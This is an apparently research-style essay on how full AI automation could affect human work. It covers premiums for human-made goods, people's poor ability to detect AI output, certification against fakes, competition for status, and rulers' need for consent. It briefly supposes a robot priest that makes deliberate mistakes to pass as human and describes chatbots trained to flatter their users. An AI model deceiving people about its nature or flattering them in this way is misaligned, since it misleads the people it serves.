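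Knowing who made a work of art also affects the feelings it arouses. PsyPost covers five experiments with more than 1,500 people. In the first, visitors to two major art museums looked at paintings of human suffering. The results supported the researchers' prediction that people would feel less awe, and therefore less empathy, if they knew that AI had made a painting.

People value human involvement less in advice, at least when the question has a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann point to earlier experiments in which people making actual choices preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Chen and colleagues note that people resist algorithms mainly for tasks they regard as subjective. This fits Imas's example of the doctor, whom patients might want more for comfort than for the diagnosis.

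None of these results shows how much people would pay for human involvement. Someone who prefers a human's sympathy might still refuse to pay $100 an hour for it, especially if she can call her sister instead.

### Cafés, image libraries and chess

Imas's main example from business is Starbucks. The company spent years automating its coffee-making and standardising its service to raise its thin profit margins, then concluded this was a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading more customers to stay. Starbucks rolled back some of its automation and hired more baristas for each café.

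This is useful evidence because Starbucks had a strong reason to cut labour costs and could see its own sales figures. But it changed several things at once, including adding ceramic cups and comfortable chairs, so it is hard to know how much the extra staff contributed. The staff may also have shortened queues or kept the tables clean, which robots would do in a fully automated economy. The example would be much stronger if some cafés had kept the new cups and chairs but used capable robots instead of the extra staff.

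An online image marketplace comes closer to a proper test. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares sales before and after the platform allowed AI images, which it labeled. Total sales rose, but AI displaced human creators (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*). If buyers had been willing to pay much more for human images, the labels would have helped them find them. But someone who needs a picture for an advertisement probably doesn't care who made it.

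Fortune (2026) covers research that found AI-made apps to be unpopular. One of the researchers, Zhang, suggests two reasons. AI lets inexperienced people publish apps, and those apps may be worse. Buyers may also want something with human value added when an app is obviously the work of AI. Only this preference for human work would create a premium for human-made apps, and it would last as AI improved. The quality problem would disappear once AI could make good apps without expert help.

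Chess is the best-known case of people still watching humans do something machines do better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any person. Yet the 2024 world championship match, played between two people, had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Computer matches would offer better moves, but spectators watch people to see whether a particular player can cope with pressure, recover from a mistake or beat a rival.

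That makes chess a human-intrinsic good in Trammell's sense, and it shows that demand for such goods can last for decades after machines surpass people. Chess is a less hopeful example for employment because, as in music, a few performers can serve a large audience. Most people who enjoy playing chess will never earn anything from it.

### From today's premium to an automated economy

The goods most likely to earn a premium for human involvement seem to be those that connect the buyer with a particular person, such as a unique work of art, sympathy, or a contest between people. The premium looks small or absent for casual games, the ending of a short story and illustrations. Research at King's College London also finds that people choose human-made creative products more often, with considerable differences between categories. But most of the evidence for the first group of goods consists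 of ratings, choices or attention, and the art prints are the main case here in which a premium showed up in prices.

A small average premium could still support some makers. If one buyer in ten would pay double for a human-made product and the others would pay nothing extra, the average premium would be only 10%. An experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss that, but makers could earn a living by selling to the buyers who would pay double. Abel and Johnson's experiment gives no sign of such a group among readers of short stories, because the whole distribution of offers was about the same with either label. Nobody has shown that the same is true of furniture, restaurants or nursing.

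The experiments also took place while people still made many of the things on sale. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that they show people will pay more for work labelled as human, but not how demand would change once AI products filled the market. The paper predicts that human-made goods could become status symbols that people want more as the price rises, but acknowledges that nobody has systematically documented this yet. Demand for human-made goods could also fall if people who grew up with AI art didn't find it cold.

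How much makers gain from automation depends heavily on whether the premium is a percentage or a fixed amount. Suppose a machine-made bowl costs $20 and a handmade one sells for $28, a premium of 40%, or $8. Machines then make everything else 20 times cheaper while buyers' incomes stay the same, so a machine-made bowl costs $1. If buyers still pay 40% more, the handmade bowl sells for $1.40, which buys the potter only as many machine-made goods as $28 did before, so she gains nothing from the lower prices. If buyers still pay $8 more, she gets $9, enough for nine machine-made bowls.

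In Trammell's model, labour keeps a high share of income only if human services become far more expensive relative to machine-made goods, so a steady percentage premium wouldn't be enough. An experiment that compares two labels at today's prices can't show whether human services would become that expensive, even if it finds a large premium. Researchers could test this better by giving participants different amounts of machine-made goods and asking how much they would trade for something human-made. If people with a hundred times as many goods offered only slightly more of them, human work would probably stay a small part of a very rich economy.

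## Imitation, proof of human origin and changing tastes

Even if buyers will pay extra for human work, their money may end up going to machine work. Korinek and Juelfs call a job "nostalgic" if a machine could do it as well or better and people keep it only because somebody wants a person to do it. Their examples include priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs can last only while buyers can tell human work from machine work, still prefer people when machines do better, and have income to spend on people.

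*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) restates their account of how such jobs might end. A robot priest with more emotional intelligence than a human one could do the job perfectly, or make a few deliberate mistakes to pass as human. AI judges might become so much fairer than human judges that leaving cases to people would be hard to defend.

### Whether people can tell the difference

Buyers can care about a difference they can't see. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* mentions a painting that sold for $2 million as a Picasso and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. Its owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual replica of Picasso's work.

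Looking closely is not a reliable way to spot AI work either. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI work from human work. Only eight of the studies' 34 accuracy estimates were clearly better than guessing: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

That count understates people's accuracy, because Ramos treated each participant as a single observation, however many items that person judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet their result isn't among the eight. People also do better when they are warned that they might be dealing with AI, though most shoppers aren't. In a small study of 21 women, those who knew that they might be talking to a chatbot judged correctly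 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those without a warning.

Listeners have trouble telling AI music from human music. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs, one by independent musicians and one made with AI. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one of the two as the AI song were right 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When the songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time. People who had played an instrument for over ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. But streaming services rarely play a similar human song for comparison. The AI songs in the study also dated from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones are probably harder to spot.

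How well people recognize AI-generated images in studies depends on how researchers choose the pictures. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people were correct about 85% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult cases, and people were correct 54% of the time. A seller passing off AI pictures as human work would also choose the most convincing ones, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a market where some sellers cheat.

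Readers can't rely on bad writing to identify AI text. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers with creative-writing training competed against three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from prompts, expert judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the human one in 82.7% of comparisons. After the models had trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. Ordinary readers preferred the AI writing in both cases. People still have an advantage in some longer work. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), keen readers compared translations of 8,000-word extracts. They struggled to identify the AI version, but its quality varied more from passage to passage than the human version's.

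Listeners may want to know whether a voice is human, or whether it belongs to a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (2026), a larger collection of judgments. In 41% of responses, listeners thought a clone and a real recording of the same speaker came from different people. However, participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) classified only 37.5% of scam call recordings correctly, which is worse than guessing.

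*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), which studied a Reddit forum whose members pool their observations, suggests that groups may detect AI-generated media better than individuals, at least for now. Public suspicion can hurt human makers. Dibia's *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% raised the possibility of AI authorship. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing.

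Hidden AI work already competes with human work. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) ran detection software on 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction. According to Dibia's summary, books with a lot of AI text reached commercial scale and took top sales ranks from books with none. None of the books with a lot of AI text disclosed its use.

### How a market without proof of origin unravels

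Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a human-made item and 40 for a machine-made one, but can't tell them apart. If half the goods labelled human-made are fake, a buyer who knows this will pay 70, the average of the two values. A maker whose costs are 80 then loses money on every sale and leaves the market, although buyers would have paid 100 for her work if they could tell it was human-made.

Her departure hurts the makers who stay, because a larger share of the items still on sale is fake. Say there are 100 genuine items and 100 fakes, and half the genuine ones cost 80 to make and half cost 65.

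| Who is still selling | Genuine items | Fakes | Price buyers will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| After makers with costs of 80 leave | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| After makers with costs of 65 leave | 0 | 100 | 40 |

In the end, every item labelled human is fake, and buyers pay what a machine-made item is worth to them. Economists call this adverse selection. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) makes the same argument about human work in general, that if buyers can't see how something was produced, anyone who used the more expensive method is at a disadvantage in the market.

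Even imperfect proof of origin can prevent this. The maker with costs of 80 can stay in business as long as no more than a third of the goods labelled human are fake. If a certificate cut the share of fakes to 10%, buyers would pay 94, and she could spend up to 14 per item on certification. Buyers in this example value human work at 60 more than machine work. If the difference were only 4, as it might be for the kinds of goods that showed little or no premium in experiments, even a cheap certificate could cost more than it was worth.

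### Certificates, records and proof of personhood

In 2026, certificates of human authorship for books relied heavily on trust. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*, an American scheme, lets authors certify that a person wrote the text of their book. The Writers' Union of Canada launched a similar label for its almost 3,000 members in late November. The label allows AI for tasks such as research and outlining, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

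In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, Degen (2026) recalls that one of the first questions he heard about the Canadian label was how the union would check that authors used it honestly. He thinks critics focus too much on absolute proof, and he dislikes the trend of secretly running other people's writing through AI detectors. The arithmetic above partly supports him, because a label that most authors use honestly can keep a market going, although cheats can earn more from the label as buyers come to trust it.

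If a machine-made item costs 5 to produce, selling it honestly for 40 earns 35, while selling it with a false certificate for 94 earns 89. If checks catch only one fake in twenty, the penalty would have to be at least 1,080 to cancel out the extra 54. Losing the right to use a label is a much smaller punishment for most people, though it could ruin a well-known novelist who depends on her reputation.

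Books By People, a British organisation, checks more thoroughly. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*, it registers and interviews publishers, then examines each book's manuscript history and copyright agreements and runs a "signature analysis". In music, Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) argues that musicians' own declarations aren't enough and that certification should be independent.

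Such checks take time, and the cost is hardest on small makers. If a thorough check cost $500, it would add 5 cents a copy to a novel that sells 10,000 copies, $5 a copy to one that sells 100, and the full $500 to a one-off painting. Setting up a scheme also costs money. Degen says the Canadian label took half a year of legal, design and communications work, even though it leaves authors to certify their own books.

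The schemes also need a rule for how much help from AI is too much. An author who writes every sentence herself but takes the plot from a chatbot might qualify for one label and not for another. Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure instead. But people tend to rate work lower once they know that AI was involved, so creators who expect to lose customers by disclosing have a reason to keep quiet. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) points out that the same AI content can attract very different levels of interest depending on whether its creator admits to using AI, hides it or gets caught.

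A provenance record is an alternative to taking the maker's word. A camera can attach a digital signature to a photograph when someone takes it, and a word processor can log how a text developed. The record shows whether anyone altered the file afterwards. But someone can photograph an AI image on a screen or retype a chatbot's story, and an AI agent could produce a convincing series of drafts. Watermarks, which AI companies hide in their systems' output, identify machine work instead. Not every AI system adds one, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person made something.

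Proof of personhood is a way of showing that an account belongs to a real person who doesn't already have another one. A service might scan each applicant's iris or check a passport. This would stop one company from posing as 10,000 novelists, but it wouldn't show who wrote the novels, because real people can put their names on novels that machines wrote.

Full automation would make such signatures cheap. In the example above, a company could pay up to 54 for a person's name on each machine-made item and still earn at least as much as it would by selling the item honestly. Since many people would have little else to sell, competition among them would probably push the fee far lower. Limiting signatures wouldn't help much. If each person could certify only two novels a year, five billion people could still certify ten billion. The signers would earn a little from being human, but people who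 really wrote their novels would still face the same fakes.

The best protection against imitation may be to watch the work happen. Someone who sits in the room while a pianist plays, or takes lessons from the same teacher for years, doesn't need a certificate to show that the work is human. Imitating the pianist or the teacher would take a robot that could pass for human at close range, which is much harder to make than a convincing recording. So imitation threatens books, recordings and pictures sooner than nursing, teaching or live music.

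### Whether the preference will last

People can go on valuing human work and still stop buying it. Suppose a patient would pay $50 extra to see a human doctor. If an AI doctor's better diagnosis is worth $20 to her, she chooses the human. If AI improves until the difference is worth $200, she chooses the AI, even though she would still pay $50 extra for a human. Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, thinks it unlikely that many people would insist on a human however good the alternative became. He also warns against confusing what people want with how they used to get it. Many accountants' clients just wanted to file their taxes and switched to software, though accountants could say that clients valued the personal touch.

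Keeping people in a job can also mean losing more output over time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* simulates a government that slows automation to keep wages growing. The lost output is small at first but eventually approaches everything the economy could have produced. That result concerns automation in general, and a society could keep human pianists indefinitely while losing little output. Human judges would be harder to keep if millions of automated businesses had to wait for their rulings.

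The preference might also fade as people get used to machines. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who had already used AI for a task tended to want more of that task automated. Using AI may have increased their desire for automation, or people who like automation may just try it first. Sometimes people prefer a machine because no person is involved. In *Human or Robot?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied 241,517 choices between robots and human couriers at Alibaba's delivery stations in China. Customers were more likely to choose a robot for parcels with private contents, though they preferred people in bad weather.

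AI companions are a harder test, because company is among the things people seem most likely to want from other people. Susskind lists machines that already provide some of it, including a robotic seal that comforts dementia patients and chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai, which respond to each user's tastes. Some people accept comfort from these machines, but that doesn't show they want less of it from other people.

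Even so, AI companions could take customers from people who hope to earn a living from conversation and comfort. A teenager who talks to one can keep all her friends and still decide that she doesn't need to pay a counsellor. Susskind argues that people may want someone who actually feels their distress, which AI hasn't been shown to do. But demand depends on what customers believe, and some may come to believe their AI companion feels for them.

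AI music has also found an audience. Figueiredo and colleagues write that by 2025, projects releasing only AI music, such as The Velvet Sundown, were reaching millions of streams. They also describe an earlier comparison in which participants generally preferred AI songs to those by independent musicians. But stream counts don't show whether listeners knew the music was AI-generated, and someone who enjoys an AI song may still pay to see a human singer in concert.

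Imas expects the preference for human work to last because he thinks it comes from deep features of human desire. He borrows from the philosopher René Girard the idea that people want what others can't have, and traces it back through Rousseau and Hobbes to Augustine. Since this desire depends on comparison, getting richer doesn't satisfy it. Evolution may help explain the preference for human work. For most of human history, people depended on the regard of others in their group, so a desire for human attention and approval would have been useful long before anyone could buy either. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*, Puntoni likewise expects people to keep wanting uniqueness in goods that express who they are, perhaps even more as machines do more.

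This is a good reason to think that people will always care about one another, but weaker evidence that they will always pay human makers, because substitutes can satisfy old desires. People evolved a taste for sweetness when it came mainly from fruit and honey, and they now also satisfy it with refined sugar and artificial sweeteners. An artificial companion that always listens might similarly satisfy the desire for attention. The desire for exclusive things doesn't require paying a human maker either, since land and old paintings are exclusive too. I expect the preference for human makers to last longest where buyers care about a particular person, and to fade where they avoid machine-made things only because they are unfamiliar.

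### Where the customers' money comes from

Even a lasting preference for human-made work earns makers nothing if their customers have no money. In the interview *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek*, Pethokoukis (2022) asked whether people could always find something to trade with more productive machines. Korinek replied that they might, but the terms could leave them too little to live on.

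People can't solve this problem just by buying from one another. Suppose makers spend 40% of their income on other makers' work and the rest on machine-made food, housing and energy. If customers with other sources of income, such as dividends or benefits, spend $100 million on human work, the makers' total income is

$100 million / (1 − 0.4) = about $167 million.

If the makers spent 90% of their income on one another's work, the total would be $1 billion. But in both cases the total would fall to zero if the outside spending did, because some of the money spent in each round goes to the owners of machines and none of it comes back.

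How other income is distributed also affects which makers can earn a living. If 1,000 owners each spend $1 million a year on human work, the total is $1 billion, enough to pay a million makers $1,000 each. The owners might spend it on private chefs and portraits. If ten million households received $100 each instead, more of the money might go to local music teachers and cafés, although the households would probably spend much of it on machine-made goods.

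People would be in the worst position in places where few of their neighbours have other income. Teaching, nursing and live performance are hard to fake, but they usually need customers nearby who can pay. A singer in a poor town could sell recordings to rich listeners abroad, but they would struggle to tell her songs from a machine's.

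## People as audiences and rivals in competition for status

People with nothing to sell may still matter to the rich as an audience. Someone who owns a million robots can have them build her a palace, but she may also want other people to admire it and to know that it is bigger than theirs. If only people can give her that status, they will still have something she wants after their work has lost its value.

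### Why rank depends on other people

The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that well-off people spend much of their money to show others their status. He called this conspicuous consumption. An expensive shoe with a designer's logo may be no better than a cheap one, but the logo lets other people see that it was expensive. Veblen thought economic growth could never satisfy the desire for status, because everyone wants to outdo everyone else.

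Fred Hirsch developed the related idea of positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Growth can give everyone more bread but not the best house in town. Suppose three collectors bidding for a Van Gogh can spend up to $10 million, $8 million and $5 million. The richest gets it for a little over $8 million. If growth makes all three ten times as rich, the same collector gets it for a little over $80 million. Hirsch expected contests like this to become more important as growth met ordinary wants.

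People can buy a painting, but they can't buy other people's admiration. Brennan and Pettit (2000) argue in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* that esteem is scarce because people judge one another by comparison. Someone who doesn't clean up after her dog attracts contempt if most dog owners do. A householder who picks up the litter outside her gate wins admiration if most others ignore theirs, but she would win less if all her neighbours did the same.

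Esteem is also involuntary. A woman can't decide to think well of a bad pianist, even if he offers her $1,000. But Brennan and Pettit point out that she can choose whether to pay attention to him, speak well of him to others or associate with him in public. If she openly does any of this for money, she looks insincere. The exchange works better when she really admires him and neither of them thinks of it as a trade, even though she would drift away if he gave her nothing in return.

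In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued that a person becomes fully self-conscious only through recognition by another self-conscious being. In his story, two people fight for recognition and risk their lives to prove that they care about more than staying alive. If one dies, the survivor has nobody to recognise him. If one gives in, he becomes a bondsman and the other becomes his master. The master gets recognition, but Hegel calls it "one-sided and unequal" because it comes from someone who depends on him.

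According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, the master remains unsatisfied because he doesn't regard the bondsman as an autonomous and competent judge. Only an order in which people have rights and recognise one another can give him what he wanted. The philosopher Alexandre Kojève, quoted in *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*, called the master's position "an existential impasse".

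If powerful people felt this way, they would have a selfish reason to leave others free, but Hegel's story is weak evidence that they do. Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, notes that some scholars don't think the passage is about social practices or history. Real masters could also get recognition from one another. A Roman senator could think his slaves' opinions worthless and still enjoy the respect of other senators for owning so many slaves. So even if people need recognition from equals, a small circle of them may be enough.

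### People to employ and display

The senator's slaves raised his status as possessions, whatever they thought of him. Free people could raise an employer's status too. Some scholars have extended Veblen's argument to a world in which goods are no longer scarce. They imagine that everyone has a machine that makes anything for free, so designer shoes no longer impress anyone. But each person still has only 24 hours a day, so people who want to stand out look for things that take up someone else's time, such as hand-sewn clothes.

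The buyer would have to give the seller something she couldn't get from her own machine, often his own time. So people would keep working for one another. They would still need money and a labour market, because a good tailor wouldn't always want what his customers could do for him. Some people would earn more than others, since buyers wouldn't value everyone's time equally.

Competition for status gives people a reason to buy human work, because it is scarce, even if they don't think it is better or more meaningful. Shirtmakers already sell machine-made shirts with embroidered initials that make them look handmade. But land and old paintings are also scarce and would confer status just as well. And the argument fails if machines can make convincing copies of people, because human time would then no longer be scarce.

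A more serious problem is that employing people shows status only if their time is expensive. In the thought experiment it is expensive because everyone owns a free machine and can turn down work. If a few people owned the machines and everyone else was desperate for income, human time would be cheap and having servants would be little sign of status. In Victorian Britain, so many people needed work that even modest middle-class households could afford a maid. Richer families stood out by employing footmen, and they paid tall footmen more.

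The number of people employed to display their employers' status could also be small. If the world's 100,000 richest people each kept 100 attendants, they would employ ten million people, or about one in 800 of the world's population. They might compete by hiring more attendants, but they might just as well compete by buying yachts. An attendant can refuse to keep her employer company, but her employer can easily replace her unless she is a famous chef or a Nobel laureate.

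### People to impress

An audience can be far larger than a household staff. Imas observes that very rich people spend much of their time on online platforms, trying to get other people to hear and discuss their thoughts. They can't buy strangers' interest, even if they pay someone to write their posts.

*Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (Brennan and Pettit, 2004) argues that the value of esteem depends on the size and quality of the audience. A good audience pays attention, can tell good work from bad, and includes people whom others respect. A programmer who solves a hard problem on a mailing list for Linux experts reaches such an audience. She may value their esteem more than that of a million strangers who don't understand what she did.

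Attention is scarce even when everything else is cheap. If 100 people each wanted an hour a day of everyone's attention, there wouldn't be enough hours in the day. So the rich might compete harder for attention as other things became easier to get.

That doesn't mean that they would pay the audience. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion, partly for status in Trammell's view. Twitter had about 240 million daily users, so he paid roughly $180 for each of them. All of that money went to Twitter's shareholders and none to its users as such. (He was also buying a business, so the price doesn't show what the audience alone was worth to him.)

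A single follower has very little bargaining power. Suppose a woman would pay up to $50 million a year to keep her ten million followers. That is $5 a year per follower, and she probably wouldn't notice if one left. She would notice if half left together, but they would have to organise, and many enjoy following her. She might also care mainly about a few hundred critics or business rivals, who would have much more leverage than everyone else.

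Some rulers have forced people to listen. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, the emperor Nero let nobody leave the theatre while he sang, and he had more than 5,000 young men trained to applaud. He couldn't order them to admire his singing, but the power to withhold admiration gave the audience leverage only if he could tell real admiration from fear and cared about the difference.

### People to outrank

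In his essay for Forethought, Trammell argues that competition for status would eventually help to reduce labour's share of income. He expects the rich to begin by bidding up the price of scarce things, including human labour. But they can also win status by owning impressive businesses, such as sports teams, newspapers and space companies. In the purest form of this competition, they vie to top the list of the world's richest people.

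People who compete over how much capital they own buy machines rather than the services of footmen or pianists. Because they save more than others, they also gain a growing share of all wealth. Trammell concludes that two such competitors could, in principle, be enough to drive capital's share of income to 1, once building machines requires no labour.

Whether two rivals would be enough depends on what they want. Suppose they own a and b machines, and the first wants the largest possible share of the total, a/(a + b). If both own K machines, one more raises her share by about

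1/(4K).

If she and her rival both had ten times as many machines, an extra one would help her only a tenth as much. The value of her stock relative to human services would therefore stay the same as the machines multiplied. This rivalry would stop the capital share from falling to zero, but it wouldn't drive the share to one.

Now suppose she cares only about being ahead. Then the rival with more machines always wins, and capital's share of income approaches 1, as Trammell describes. Real rivals probably care about being ahead, about how far ahead they are, and about other things too.

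In the interview with Patel, Imas replied that the rich have usually wanted wealth partly so that their peers and communities would admire them, and gave the example of past industrialists who built libraries. Patel thought they built them because they were going to die, and Imas agreed that living forever would change his story. He had no answer to the possibility that wealth could become so concentrated that a few unusual people would decide what the economy produced.

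Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 2,500 libraries, which shows that status contests can benefit the public. If rich people competed to be the most generous, they would need people to receive their help and people to praise them for it. But the public can't make them compete over generosity rather than over who owns the most machines.

A contest needs only two rivals, and either could spoil it by dropping out. The billions of people poorer than both have no such power, because they are outranked whether or not they take any interest in the contest.

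### One ranking or many

Wealth is only one way of ranking people, and those without capital might do better in another. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, asks what would happen if human presence became the main scarcity and people competed to be liked. The pessimistic answer is a society like the one in "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, where people rate every interaction out of five stars and their overall scores determine their place in society. Everyone there is sweet and dull because they are all pursuing the same score.

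Ordinary people have less power in this system than their ability to give anyone one star suggests. A consultant in the episode tells the heroine that she needs good ratings from highly rated people, so those at the bottom have little to withhold. They can also lose a flat or a seat on a plane because of a low score.

Willemyns thinks that much of what is wrong with this world comes from its single ranking, and she doesn't expect a real economy of human presence to have one. She borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that society consists of separate fields, each with its own hierarchy. A junior academic, for example, compares himself with other academics and doesn't much envy a hedge fund manager. AI could increase the number of fields by making it cheap to produce things for tiny audiences, much as the internet helped fans of marble racing find one another.

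More fields would give more people a chance to be near the top of one. Splitting a single ranking of a million people into 10,000 fields of 100 would raise the number of people in a top ten from ten to 100,000, but each of them would have an audience of only about 100. Willemyns also warns that hierarchies within small fields can be steep, with the best reviewer of fountain pens getting far more attention than the tenth best.

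The fields might not stay separate either. Brennan and Pettit suggest that good reputations in different fields strengthen each other. If R₁ and R₂ measure someone's standing in two fields, her overall reputation is

R₁ + R₂ + cR₁R₂,

where c is a positive number. If both reputations are 3 and c is 0.5, the total is 10.5, although the separate reputations add up to only 6. People who do well in several fields would therefore pull ahead of those known for one thing, and something like a general ranking could return. Wealth and fame already carry over from one field to another.

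Many status rankings still seem better than one. Someone whose chess club respects her has less need of a billionaire's approval and can more easily refuse to flatter him. But she may have to flatter him anyway if she needs his money.

### Machine audiences

An AI system can flatter someone who wants status, and it costs far less than human flatterers. Fake admirers existed before AI. Opera houses in nineteenth-century Paris hired people to clap, and an American company called Devumi sold fake social media followers to actors, athletes and musicians until it closed in 2018. In both cases the buyers hoped the fake audience would help them win the regard of real people, which works only as long as people can't tell which admirers are fake.

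Other products are open about the audience being artificial. On SocialAI, an app launched in 2024, the user is the only person, and AI followers of the types he chooses, such as fans or sceptics, answer everything he posts. Many AI companions also praise their users. Such products show that some people like artificial attention, but not that they would give up human attention for it.

The closest experimental evidence concerns sympathy, not admiration. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's study, people felt less heard by AI messages when the messages were labeled as coming from AI. Similarly, people might value praise less, but still value it somewhat, if they knew it came from a machine.

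AI audiences would do well on several of Brennan and Pettit's measures. They can be as large as the owner can afford, they never stop paying attention, and they may be excellent judges. Chess players already value a machine's opinion. Chess.com analyses games with a chess engine and marks exceptional moves as "brilliant", and players proudly share these moves online. They trust the engine because it plays better than any person and has no reason to flatter them, but they share the moves because they want other people to see them.

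The master in Hegel's story wanted recognition from someone both competent and autonomous. A chess engine is competent but not autonomous. A chatbot that a company has trained to please its users is in much the same position as the bondsman, and its praise seems hollow for the same reason. The stricter accounts of recognition described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also require that the giver can see the other as free and equal, and that each can hold the other to account.

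Future AI systems might come closer to giving an owner regard worth having. Suppose she spends years working with one that has its own standards, tells her when her ideas are bad and sometimes refuses to help. She may come to see it as a peer and care about its opinion, whether or not it is conscious. For its regard to be worth having, she would have to leave it some independence, just as Hegel's argument implies that she should leave people free. But with a few such systems for company, she might not need people's regard at all.

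People also have practical reasons to care who thinks well of them. People treat someone better when they admire them, so a person with artificial fans but no human friends would miss out on invitations, favours and perhaps marriage. In the interview with Patel, Imas suggested that evolution might preserve the preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Evolution also takes many generations, while automation could happen within one.

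People could also come to have these practical reasons for impressing machines. If AI systems decided who got loans, medical treatment or computing power, people might try to impress them, as they now try to impress employers, without believing that the machines feel any admiration.

### Audiences wanted for their inferiority

People could suffer as an audience even if machines never replaced them in that role. Augustine, whom Imas cites, wrote about the lust for mastery, and Rousseau thought people needed others to regard them as superior. Someone with a strong desire for mastery or superiority may want people around her because they are weaker than she is. An obedient robot may not satisfy that desire, because it was built only to obey.

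How an owner who cares about status treats other people depends on how she measures it. Suppose she has $10 billion and lives among 10,000 people with $50,000 each. She could double everyone else's wealth for $500 million, or 5% of her own. If she cares only about being the richest person in town, she loses no status by doing so. But if she cares about how many times richer she is than her neighbours, the gift reduces that ratio from 200,000 to 95,000. She would object even if somebody else paid, because the ratio would still fall to 100,000.

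An owner like this might support people and still keep them dependent. If she gives her neighbours shares in her company, they can ignore her afterwards, but if she gives them an allowance that she can cancel at any time, they have to stay polite for as long as they need the money. She loses something if they leave, but she can keep them by paying just enough to live on and making sure they have nowhere else to go.

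Hegel's argument suggests that this deference would disappoint her, but she may not want her neighbours' esteem. Like the Roman senator, she can get esteem from other owners by using her neighbours to show how powerful she is. This can work even if her neighbours don't respect her, as long as they obey her where other owners can see it.

Most rich people may not want to dominate anyone, and some would find it repulsive. But people who depended on a few owners for their income couldn't count on getting a kind one. People with enough income of their own could leave an owner who enjoyed humiliating them, so she would have to pay them a great deal to keep them.

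## Why rulers have needed consent, and what automation changes

Even people with enough income of their own need a government to protect it. In a fully automated economy, shares, land and benefits would be worth little unless the government enforced people's rights to them. So it matters whether the people running the government would still need anything from the public.

David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), was surprised by how easily a few people govern the many. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his soldiers to follow him.

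Hume considered the objection that people obey tyrants out of fear. He replied that a tyrant is only one man, and "his bodily force can reach but a small way". People fear him because others carry out his orders, and those others need some reason to obey him. This reply would not hold for a ruler with an army of obedient machines, because his own force could reach everyone.

Hume used "opinion" to mean a belief that the government is useful or has a right to its power, not an agreement to be governed. In *Of the Original Contract*, he distanced himself from philosophers who thought that people owe a government allegiance only because they have promised it.

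In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber also treated legitimacy as a belief. People may think a ruler has the right to command because of custom, because he seems to have extraordinary gifts, or because he came to power under valid laws. Weber wrote that a ruler can sometimes ignore what helpless subjects believe if he and his staff have the same interests, but that what the staff believe about him still matters.

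Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned similar ideas into a theory of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler gets his money, information and means of punishment from people who cooperate with him, so they can bring him down by refusing. In March 1920, for example, soldiers seized Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in charge of the German government. Workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and officials at the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp gave up after four days.

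A weak point in Sharp's theory is that refusing works only if many people do it together. A clerk who refuses on her own loses her job and changes nothing. A government that most people hate can survive for decades if each of them expects the rest to obey, so consent in this sense doesn't require approval.

### Taxes, enforcement and administration

Legitimacy saves a ruler money and trouble. People who think a government has the right to rule are more willing to pay taxes and obey laws when nobody is watching, and soldiers and officials are more willing to follow its orders. Legitimacy also makes foreign governments more willing to deal with a ruler, and powerful people at home less likely to fight over who is in charge.

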